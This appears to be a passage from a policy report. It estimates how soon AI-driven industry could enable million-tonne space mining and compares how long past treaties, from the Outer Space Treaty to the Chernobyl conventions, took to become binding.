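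Much of the disagreement between those who would hurry and those who would wait is about how soon large-scale extraction could begin and how fast states can make law. There is time to wait if extraction is forty years away, or if AI helps governments conclude a treaty in one year, but not if extraction could begin in ten years and a treaty takes fifteen. Evidence about speed cannot show whether a rule would last. Even if a mining treaty entered into force years before extraction began, a state that AI had made far stronger than the rest might still leave it.

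## How soon advanced AI could make large-scale extraction possible

Before an AI-driven industry could mine a million tonnes a year off Earth, AI would have to become able to do nearly all research work, automated factories would have to start multiplying, and some of that industry would have to work in space. Forecasters publish new AI timelines every few months, but only a handful of researchers have estimated how fast automated industry could grow, and hardly anyone has estimated how long it would take to set up a self-reproducing mine on the Moon. It is safer to estimate the time for each step separately before adding them up.

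### When AI can do nearly all research work

Many forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks on internal performance data and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

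The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the central number because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, revised its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, which roughly means that an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They assume for the 2027 date that nobody deliberately slows development, although the group is calling for a pause.

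Lifland and colleagues got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 by extending recent trends, and February 2027 from their full model after adjusting it to fit METR's estimate. But three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%. That forecast was so far off that the model is a weak basis for predicting a date only months away.

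The group's forecasts also change a lot. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, another member, Brendan Halstead, gave that milestone only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Other commentators have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed progress. Early in 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by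 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. Researchers can measure whether an idea makes training more efficient, so a system that keeps trying and combining ideas can make progress without new theory.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still do poorly in fields where data is hard to collect. This is the most important objection for space mining, which needs advances in robotics, materials and chemical processing.

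Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli finds some employees' reports of working up to twelve times faster with AI implausible. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of its headcount they would give up to avoid going back from its newest models to an older one. The median answer was 40%, which implies a gain of about 1.3 times. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI did not ask about giving up AI altogether.

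Experts surveyed in the spring expected a much longer wait, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They forecast when most of the panel would agree that an AI system could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combined with the 80% chance that it happens, these dates imply an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

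The survey closed on 11 May, well before METR's report, and its forecasts may already have been out of date. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated its pace. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it even more.

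In February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a combined forecast that general AI would arrive in mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. To count, the AI must pass a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with a judge who is trying to expose it as an AI.

| Source | When | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
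| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | Outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
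| Metaculus users | Feb 2025 | General AI that passes a set of tests | Mid-2030 |

The 2027 dates depend heavily on one company's recent record, and the 2050 date comes from people whose recent forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. A range from 2027 to 2050 covers both, and the newest evidence favours the earlier half.

### How fast automated industry could double

Binder sets out the full calculation behind his yearly doubling in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The US government's purchasing tables cover about 400 industries, and further tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. If exports are left out, all output goes to one of four uses:

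*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx* + *c*

Here *x* is each industry's yearly output. *Ax* is the materials and parts industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *c* is what people consume. *B* is the equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so *gBx* is the new equipment required to grow at the rate *g*. Setting *c* to zero and solving for *g* gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can keep growing together.

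Suppose a toy economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires a dollar's worth of equipment to make. That leaves 55 cents for new equipment, so the economy grows at 55% a year and doubles in about 15 months.

Binder first assumes that labour is free, and then adds the costs that would slow growth one at a time. His rates correspond to these doubling times in years:

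| What the calculation includes | Plants staffed around the clock, with normal stoppages | Every plant running every hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus delays in building and delivery | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus consumption by people | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The result depends little on robots being cheap. Binder assumes robot bodies cost $30,000 each. If they cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years at plants with normal stoppages. Consumption matters more, because every house or meal uses output that could have gone into another factory.

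These rates apply to an economy already arranged for growth, in which machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the United States today, and construction would make up about a fifth. Reaching that state would take time, so output would not start doubling every year as soon as AI became capable enough. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

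Later growth could be faster. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the assumption that factories keep using today's methods. Automated plants would not need offices or driver's cabs. They could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some older methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage once robots make labour cheap. With changes like these, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months, without any new technology beyond the AI and robots.

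All of this assumes full automation. One reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip factories might be hard to double every year, but thought this probably would not prevent fast growth. Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, and commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could run mines, factories and chip plants without people. Cotra thinks this is close, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

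### From yearly to weekly doubling

Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar look further ahead in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They divide the growth into three phases.

In the first phase, AI directs human workers. It might watch a job through a worker's phone and give advice as they work. Better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

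In the second phase, robots take over physical work and build more robots. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that a fully automated stock would at first double in about a year. One of its methods starts from US manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its own equipment and buildings. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which round-the-clock work and better management would shorten. Davidson and Hadshar say Binder and a colleague suggested this method, so their agreement with his result confirms it less strongly than it appears to.

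Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on how costs have fallen in other industries.

The third phase is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from tiny components. Small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on speed. Davidson and MacAskill use the same three phases in a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, and discuss the case for weekly doubling.

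There is much less evidence for weekly doubling than for yearly doubling. Binder's estimate starts from records of real factories, whereas fruit flies are evidence only that something can reproduce that fast. Nobody has designed a machine that reproduces as fast as a fruit fly and can also refine metal. Doubling times of four months to two years therefore seem most useful for planning, though much shorter times are a remote but serious possibility.

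### Launch capacity and lunar plans

Moving this growth off Earth begins with launching machinery and landing it elsewhere. SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets about 165 times in 2025, mostly to put its own communications satellites into low orbit. Its much larger Starship is meant to land about 100 tonnes on the Moon, but each ship would first have to refuel in orbit, which might take ten or more tanker flights. Starship had made eleven test flights by October 2025, none of which transferred fuel between ships. In February 2026 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon that could expand itself, which he thought possible within ten years.

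*Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* reports that NASA plans to fly its Artemis III mission in 2027 and return to the lunar surface in 2028. China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. It has also announced a robotic mission to look for ice near the south pole and, towards the end of the decade, another to test building with lunar soil. These are exploration programmes, and neither country has announced a mine that would extract anywhere near a million tonnes a year.

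Extraction is less developed than launch. No machine appears to have produced water, oxygen or metal on the Moon. NASA's VIPER rover, which will drill up to a metre down in search of ice near the south pole, was due to travel on a Blue Origin lander in late 2027. If it succeeds, engineers will know more about where the ice is and how hard it is to drill, but they will still have to build a machine to process it.

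Distance could also slow growth. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models a simple economy where new equipment starts work only after a delay *T*. If equipment would grow at a rate *a* without the delay, its growth rate *g* with the delay satisfies *g* = *a*e^(−*gT*). A two-year delay turns a one-year doubling time into two years, and a one-month doubling time into eight months. On the Moon, most of the delay would come from construction, but sending machines on to distant asteroids could add years of transit.

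### A lunar industry from eight tonnes

The best-known model of lunar industry comes from a 2013 paper by the physicist Philip Metzger and colleagues, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*. Tolley, a biology lecturer, described it for the website Centauri Dreams. The plan starts with a "seed" of about 7.7 tonnes, roughly what an Apollo lunar module weighed at touchdown. The seed consists of excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell factory, eight 3D printers, three assembly robots and a power system.

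People on Earth would first control the machines by radio. Each generation would take about two years to build the next. The second and third would be cruder, because early lunar workshops could not match factories on Earth, but quality would recover by the fourth. Electronics would come from Earth until the machines could make chips on the Moon, in about the fifth generation. After six generations, or twelve years, the industry could have close to 100,000 tonnes of equipment. The amount of equipment would double about once a year, while deliveries from Earth would stay below 100 tonnes every two years.

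The seed's specifications allow a rough check on the yearly doubling. Its printers can make 4 kilograms of parts an hour, so running nonstop they could match the seed's weight in 80 days. A yearly doubling therefore leaves plenty of time for assembly, repairs and darkness. The seed also digs 20 kilograms of soil an hour, or about 175 tonnes a year in continuous operation. At that rate, digging a million tonnes a year would take about 44,000 tonnes of machinery, which the industry would have after about twelve and a half doublings.

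Power is a more serious obstacle. Each seed requires 64 kilowatts, so digging a million tonnes a year would take nearly 370 megawatts. In 2025 NASA set a goal of having a 100-kilowatt reactor ready to launch to the Moon by 2030. The mine would need about 3,700 such reactors. Solar cells made on the Moon could in principle supply that much power, but most of the surface is dark for two weeks at a time.

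The least convincing part of the plan is making chips on the Moon within about a decade of landing the first seed, since chip plants on Earth depend on very pure chemicals and specialised tools from many suppliers. Metzger and colleagues expected the machines to depend on people on Earth for years and to become nearly autonomous only in the sixth generation. AI progress since 2013 has made earlier autonomy plausible, but the excavators and refineries still have to work in vacuum and abrasive dust.

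The machines might not need to reproduce. An industrial explosion on Earth could supply the 44,000 tonnes of machinery, shipped in about 440 Starship loads. With ten tanker flights per load, this would take nearly 5,000 launches, or about thirty years at SpaceX's 2025 pace. A much larger rocket industry could complete them in a few years. Large-scale extraction could therefore begin without a breakthrough in lunar manufacturing if industry on Earth grew fast enough and somebody wanted to pay for it.

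*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, explains why nobody can yet choose between these routes with much confidence. Researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Epoch proposes precisely defining a technology, stating assumptions about the AI that will work on it, and then estimating the time or resources required. Epoch could think of only one public example, a study in which Binder designed a simple solar power system for robots to build and found that it could double in a matter of weeks.

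The same method would suit a lunar mine. Metzger and colleagues have already defined a seed, but someone would need to estimate how long many capable AI engineers would take to get it working, given a certain number of test flights. Epoch AI accepts that such studies can fail, but points out that in 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Nobody in 1903 could have predicted when that would happen.

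### From 100 tonnes to a million

Suppose an operator has 100 tonnes of self-reproducing machinery working on the Moon, and each tonne processes one tonne of material a year. To process a million tonnes a year, the machinery must grow 10,000-fold, which takes about 13.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from 100 tonnes to a million tonnes a year |
| --- | --- |
| Two years | 26.6 years |
| One year | 13.3 years |
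| Six months | 6.6 years |
| One month | 1.1 years |

If growth speeds up as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the machinery would cross the threshold much sooner than it would at a steady rate. Starting from a one-year doubling time, it would take 5.7 years if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the amount of machinery, 8.3 years if the rate doubled after every five, and about two years if the rate doubled after each one.

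One tonne of material per tonne of machinery is a cautious assumption. Metzger's seed would process about 23 times its own weight in a year of continuous work. At that rate, 100 tonnes of machinery would need fewer than nine doublings. The example is optimistic in other respects:

- **Imported parts.** Electronics make up about 5% of the weight of Metzger's seed. If all of them had to come from Earth, a million tonnes of machinery would need about 50,000 tonnes of electronics, or 500 Starship loads. Half of those loads would have to arrive during the last doubling. With a one-month doubling time, that would mean about 250 landings in a month.
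- **Power.** Machines that run only in daylight work about half the time over most of the Moon. If nothing else changed, a one-year doubling time would become two years, and the total would rise to 26.6 years.
- **Failures.** If a fifth of the machinery broke down beyond repair each year, a one-year doubling time would lengthen to about 1.4 years and the total to nearly 19.
- **The wait for the first seed.** The calculation starts with 100 tonnes that already work. Nobody has built even one tonne of machinery that can reproduce itself from lunar soil.

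### Three dated scenarios

The scenarios below are this report's own and use the worked example's assumptions. Each date marks the start of the year, except those in the last column, which are rounded to the calendar year.

| Scenario | AI does nearly all research | First 100 tonnes work off Earth | Doubling time | A million tonnes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 2028 | 2032 | Six months | 2038 |
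| Middle | 2035 | 2043 | One year | 2056 |
| Long | 2050 | 2065 | Two years | 2091 |

The short scenario takes its AI date from the November 2026 forecasts and its doubling time from the middle of Binder's range for improved production methods. It allows only four years to design, test and land a working seed. Meeting that schedule would probably require many test flights in parallel and a rapidly growing industry on Earth. With a one-month doubling time, large-scale extraction would begin in 2033.

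The middle scenario puts the AI date between 2030, Patel's date, and 2039, the year by which the median expert saw a 25% chance of the milestone being reached, if it ever is. It allows eight years for the seed and uses Binder's basic estimate of one doubling a year. The long scenario uses the experts' median date, fifteen years of engineering and a doubling time close to Binder's estimate for when people consume part of the output. Large-scale extraction could come after 2091, or never, if nobody wanted the material or robots never completely replaced human labour.

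Given the evidence available in late 2026, the short scenario's AI date is easier to defend than the rest of the scenario. If AI could do nearly all research in 2028 but the later steps took as long as in the middle scenario, large-scale extraction would begin in 2049.

The short and long scenarios end 53 years apart. The AI date accounts for 22 of those years, the wait for a working seed accounts for 11, and the doubling time accounts for 20. More than half of the difference comes from engineering and industrial growth, which forecasters have studied far less than AI.

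## How long states have taken to agree binding rules

A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, which happens after negotiators adopt a text and enough governments ratify it, or formally accept it as law. States have taken anywhere from about three months to twenty-one years to complete both steps. The quick treaties required little that strong states were unwilling to give, while the slow ones mostly required those states to share something valuable or to accept an authority over it.

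### Eleven texts and their dates

The table covers nine attempts at binding rules and two non-binding COPUOS texts. Talks start at the first meeting where the body that wrote the text worked on it, except for the seabed mining code, where they start at the request for a work plan.

| Text | Talks began | Adopted | In force | Years of talks | Years from adoption to force | Total years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
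| Outer Space Treaty | 12 Jul 1966 | 19 Dec 1966 | 10 Oct 1967 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Moon Agreement | Apr 1972 | 5 Dec 1979 | 11 Jul 1984 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| Law of the sea convention | 3 Dec 1973 | 30 Apr 1982 | 16 Nov 1994 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 21.0 |
| Agreement revising its seabed mining part | Jul 1990 | 28 Jul 1994 | 28 Jul 1996 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Seabed mining code | Jul 2011 | Not by July 2025 | – | Over 14 | – | – |
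| Antarctic minerals convention | Jun 1982 | 2 Jun 1988 | Never | 6.0 | – | – |
| Antarctic environmental protocol | 19 Nov 1990 | 4 Oct 1991 | 14 Jan 1998 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| High seas biodiversity treaty | 4 Sep 2018 | 19 Jun 2023 | 17 Jan 2026 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Chernobyl conventions (two) | 21 Jul 1986 | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 and 26 Feb 1987 | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Nuclear power source principles | 1980 | 14 Dec 1992 | Non-binding | About 12.5 | – | – |
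| Long-term sustainability guidelines | Feb 2010 | Jun 2019 | Non-binding | 9.3 | – | – |

The nine attempts at binding rules had a median of 4.8 years of talks and 7.4 years from the first meeting to entry into force. The mining code and the Antarctic minerals convention count as slower than the median, and the two Chernobyl conventions count as one attempt, using the later date. Among the eight attempts that were adopted, the median wait for entry into force was 3.6 years.

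These figures depend on where the count starts. Malta proposed rules for the seabed in November 1967, six years before the law of the sea conference opened. Argentina submitted a draft on lunar resources in June 1970, according to Marboe's *Study of the drafting history of the Moon Agreement* (2019). A UN working group on high seas biodiversity first met twelve years before the formal conference did. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of the agreements that solar power satellites would need, raises the possibility that serious talks on the Outer Space Treaty began in 1962, which would mean the treaty took five years. If the count starts at each text's first official proposal or preparatory meeting, or at the accident for the Chernobyl conventions, the median total nearly doubles to about fourteen years.

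The table includes the Outer Space Treaty and the Chernobyl conventions because they were fast. Without them, the median total is 12.3 years. The remaining seven cases all deal at least partly with resources that somebody might want to exploit, so they are the closer comparison for space mining. However, three of these concern the seabed, so those three are not independent of one another. The table also omits proposals that never reached formal talks, which makes the record look quicker than it was.

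A treaty can enter into force with very few members, because each treaty sets the number of states that must join first. The Chernobyl conventions each needed three states and the Moon Agreement five. The law of the sea convention and the high seas treaty each needed sixty, and the Antarctic protocol needed all twenty-six states that then had a vote on Antarctic matters.

COPUOS took longer over its two non-binding texts than negotiators took over any of the treaties. Its sustainability guidelines, on matters such as sharing orbital data and avoiding collisions, took more than nine years, and the working group still left seven proposed guidelines unresolved. Two cases are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that making a text non-binding saves time. The space resources group's six-year plan is short by comparison.

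### The Outer Space Treaty, negotiated in five months

President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies on 7 May 1966. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, made a similar proposal on 30 May, and on 16 June both governments submitted complete drafts. The Legal Subcommittee met in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August and in New York for five days in September. American and Soviet diplomats settled the remaining points in private, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty on 19 December.

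*The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), by two NASA lawyers, goes through the negotiations article by article and finds few differences of substance between the American and Soviet drafts. The main difference was that the American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States gave way, and in return the Soviet Union agreed to consider American provisions on reporting and access. Delegates took a few minutes to settle Article II, the ban on appropriation that lawyers now argue over at length. The two versions were almost identical, and delegates made only minor changes.

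Delegates agreed on the first three articles quickly because these largely repeated the 1963 declaration. To get "maximum results in a minimum time", as the Belgian delegate put it, they also kept the articles on liability and the rescue of astronauts short and left the details, which would have taken longer, to separate agreements. The liability convention then took until 1972, ten years after the United States had first proposed one.

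Both powers also expected to land people on the Moon soon, and delegates wanted rules in place first. Nobody was in a hurry to mine the Moon, and a UN committee had concluded in 1959 that extensive exploitation was unlikely in the near future and did not need priority.

The powers' main motive was arms control. According to FAS's *Outer Space Treaty*, Western governments had been proposing limits on weapons in space since 1957, but the Soviet Union would not agree unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. The Soviet Union dropped that condition in 1963. The five months of negotiation in 1966 therefore came at the end of nearly a decade of argument, after the hardest issue had been settled.

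Vague wording also helped the delegates of 1966 agree, because it let them leave open how benefits would be shared. Developing countries moved a phrase about benefits for all countries, "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development", from the preamble of the Soviet draft into Article I. A few months later Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, told senators that the article stated general goals. The Senate's foreign relations committee then recorded its understanding that the article did not alter the right of the United States to decide how it shares the benefits of its space activities.

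The speed also came from Washington and Moscow's tight control of the process, which *The exclusive making of space law* (Van Eijk, 2025) documents from diplomatic archives. COPUOS had 28 members, and the two powers had negotiated over who could join. They set the dates and places of meetings between themselves, sometimes at less than two weeks' notice, which was hard on small delegations. Chad missed all the 1966 sessions. India's delegate, Krishna Rao, wrote a full draft treaty and brought it to Geneva, but a Lebanese colleague persuaded him not to submit it because it might upset the two powers.

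The text of the Outer Space Treaty was finished by 8 December 1966. That day Liberia's president, William Tubman, who did not know the text existed, asked the UN for a pause of perhaps five years in any space experiments that states had not agreed to in advance. *The New York Times* printed the text the next morning, four days before the UN Secretariat received a copy.

COPUOS decided by consensus in 1966, as it does now, but Van Eijk shows that in practice the chair asked whether anyone objected and most members kept quiet. The treaty is therefore better evidence of how fast two powers can write law when they agree than of how fast a large committee can.

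### The Moon Agreement and its promise of mining rules

The Apollo landings made the Moon's resources seem less remote, and developing countries worried that a few advanced states would take them. Argentina's 1970 draft called these resources the common heritage of all mankind, and would have made the benefits available to all peoples. The United States was among its supporters. The Soviet Union's 1971 draft left out the phrase "common heritage."

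A working group of the Legal Subcommittee took up the subject in 1972 and became stuck on three questions. Fukushima and Akiyama (2026), in *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States’ Opposition?*, trace them through the UN records:

- **Which bodies to cover.** The United States wanted rules for all celestial bodies. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with the Moon first, and Japan thought too little was known about the others.
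- **Notice of missions.** In 1972 the United States proposed that states announce each mission sixty days ahead. The Soviet Union refused.
- **Common heritage.** The Soviet Union objected in 1973 that its civil law had no concept of "heritage", so the word could have only a philosophical meaning.

The Space Studies Institute counted almost thirty drafts of the Moon Agreement's resource provisions alone between 1972 and April 1978. Austria then presented a compromise from informal talks. It kept the words "common heritage of mankind", but a Brazilian amendment added that the phrase "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". This tied the phrase's meaning to the agreement and left the mining rules for later. All 47 members of COPUOS approved the text in 1979.

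Article 11(5) of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) commits the parties to set up an international regime for exploiting lunar resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The regime must provide for orderly development, rational management and an equitable sharing of benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. This is an if-then agreement, one whose obligations begin only when a stated event occurs.

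"About to become feasible" is a weak trigger because the agreement gives no test for it and names nobody to decide when it has happened. A third of the parties can ask for a review conference, but a majority must agree to hold one. With today's seventeen parties, six could ask and nine would have to consent. The conference would have to consider the question in light of new technology. Even then, the trigger would only start another negotiation, over the same questions that the drafters could not settle in the 1970s. The agreement does not suspend mining in the meantime, although it denies anyone ownership of resources still in place.

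Other parts of the agreement are more specific. A party must report the purpose and location of each lunar mission as soon as possible after launch, and its stations may occupy only the area they need. Other parties may inspect its equipment after giving reasonable notice. During scientific work, a party may use lunar materials in quantities suited to supporting the mission. The working group in Vienna is now negotiating some rules that have been law for a few states since 1984.

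Very few states have joined the Moon Agreement. The Philippines ratified it first, in May 1981, followed by Uruguay, Chile and the Netherlands. Austria did not become the fifth state to ratify until June 1984, and the agreement came into force a month later. The United Nations status page, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists seventeen parties after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal. The United States, Russia and China never signed. France and India signed in the early 1980s but have not ratified.

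Fukushima and Akiyama attribute the adoption partly to the growth of COPUOS, which roughly doubled in size between 1959 and 1979 as newly independent countries joined. They also argue that the consensus rule pushed members towards wording they could all tolerate. That seems right, but "opposition" in their title is too strong for the American position in 1979, when the Carter administration favoured the agreement. According to L5 News' *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982), the resistance came later, from aerospace companies and the L-5 Society, a group that wanted people to settle in space. They told senators that the agreement would shut private industry out. The administration handed the matter to a committee of officials, which never reported, and Ronald Reagan's election ended the agreement's chances in the United States.

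A government's consent in Vienna is weak evidence that its country will ratify years later. The American position has since hardened. In 2020 the White House's *Encouraging International Support for the Recovery and Use of Space Resources* instructed the secretary of state to object whenever anyone treats the Moon Agreement as an expression of customary international law.

### Mining rules for the seabed and Antarctica

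In April 2026 Greece suggested to the Legal Subcommittee that the rules for the international seabed and for Antarctica could inspire its work on space resources, according to the United Nations transcript. Both are natural models because they also required states to decide who may take minerals from places that nobody owns, but their histories are discouraging.

The law of the sea conference had to settle fishing, shipping and coastal borders as well as mining, and 157 states attended its final spring session in 1982, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982). According to a United Nations account, the conference took so long because it needed a package in which every group of states could see more gains than losses. The package did not achieve this on mining. The Reagan administration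 objected to limits on seabed production and to a fund for sharing revenue, and the United States was one of four states that voted against the package.

The convention took twelve years to enter into force. The United States and several allies had begun passing their own seabed mining laws in 1980, while the conference was under way. They later agreed to respect one another's licences, much as states with space mining laws might do now. From 1990 the UN Secretary-General held talks on rewriting the disputed part. The 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed that agreement but has not ratified it or the convention.

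The convention still left the mining rules incomplete. It created the International Seabed Authority to license miners on behalf of humanity. By 2024 the authority had exploration contracts with 22 contractors, according to *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* by Reynolds, Verdon and colleagues, but it had no code for commercial extraction. Its council had asked for a work plan for the code in 2011. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the authority two years to finish. The authority missed that deadline, and its July 2025 session also ended without a code, with states still divided over royalties and environmental protection. By then The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had applied to the United States for a permit instead, under the American law of 1980.

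The code needs no ratification and already has a treaty, a secretariat and a full draft. It is probably the most worrying precedent for space, because states still disagree about how to share revenue and protect the environment despite those advantages.

The seabed also shows that early rules can leave out resources that later become valuable. The convention's mining provisions cover only minerals, because its negotiators thought nothing could live on the dark, deep seabed. In the 1970s, scientists discovered organisms there that get their energy from chemicals instead of sunlight, and companies later became interested in their genes. States extended the rules to these genetic resources in the high seas biodiversity treaty of 2023. They avoided another long dispute by accepting common heritage as a guiding principle and setting up a fund, but left the parties to decide on payments later.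 The drafts in Vienna may have a similar gap, since their narrower definition of space resources excludes solar energy.

In 1977, states agreed to hold off exploring for minerals in Antarctica while they worked on rules. Formal talks began in 1982 and produced a convention in 1988 that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. It could not enter into force unless the countries that claim Antarctic territory ratified it. In 1989, after two oil spills, one of them in Antarctica, Australia and France refused to ratify it and called for a ban on mining. Formal talks on a replacement opened in November 1990, and by October 1991 states had adopted a protocol that prohibits all mining except for scientific research.

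States agreed to ban mining in Antarctica after eleven months of talks, whereas six years of work on regulating it produced no binding rules. A ban needs no royalties, licensing body or mine inspections. Nobody had to give up an income either, because no company was ready to mine there.

### Two treaties after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. It announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms went off that day at a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away.

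Within weeks of the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, both sides of the Cold War wanted a treaty. Leaders of the seven big Western economies called for one on 5 May, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a system of prompt warning on 14 May. A week later the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene experts, who met in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed two draft conventions by 15 August. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September. The convention on early notification entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion, and the convention on assistance followed in February 1987.

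The experts started from non-binding guidelines on exchanging information and giving emergency help, which the IAEA had drawn up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and published in 1984 and 1985. Few governments had paid the guidelines much attention. Once governments wanted a treaty, its drafters could turn the guidelines into legal duties within four weeks.

The conventions also imposed light duties. The notification convention requires a state to report an accident if radiation could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state must say when and where the accident happened and supply the data others need to protect themselves. It does not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. Neither convention set safety standards for reactors or made the Soviet Union pay for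 the contamination. States adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear plants only in 1994, and it entered into force in 1996, ten years after Chernobyl.

Another nuclear accident had a much weaker effect. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada pressed for rules, and the Legal Subcommittee took up the question in 1980. The resulting principles on nuclear power sources, adopted in 1992, are not binding. The accident had harmed almost nobody, and the states that flew reactors in space wanted to keep flying them. A shock can speed up a rule that powerful states are ready to accept, but it may do little to persuade them to accept one they oppose.

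### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

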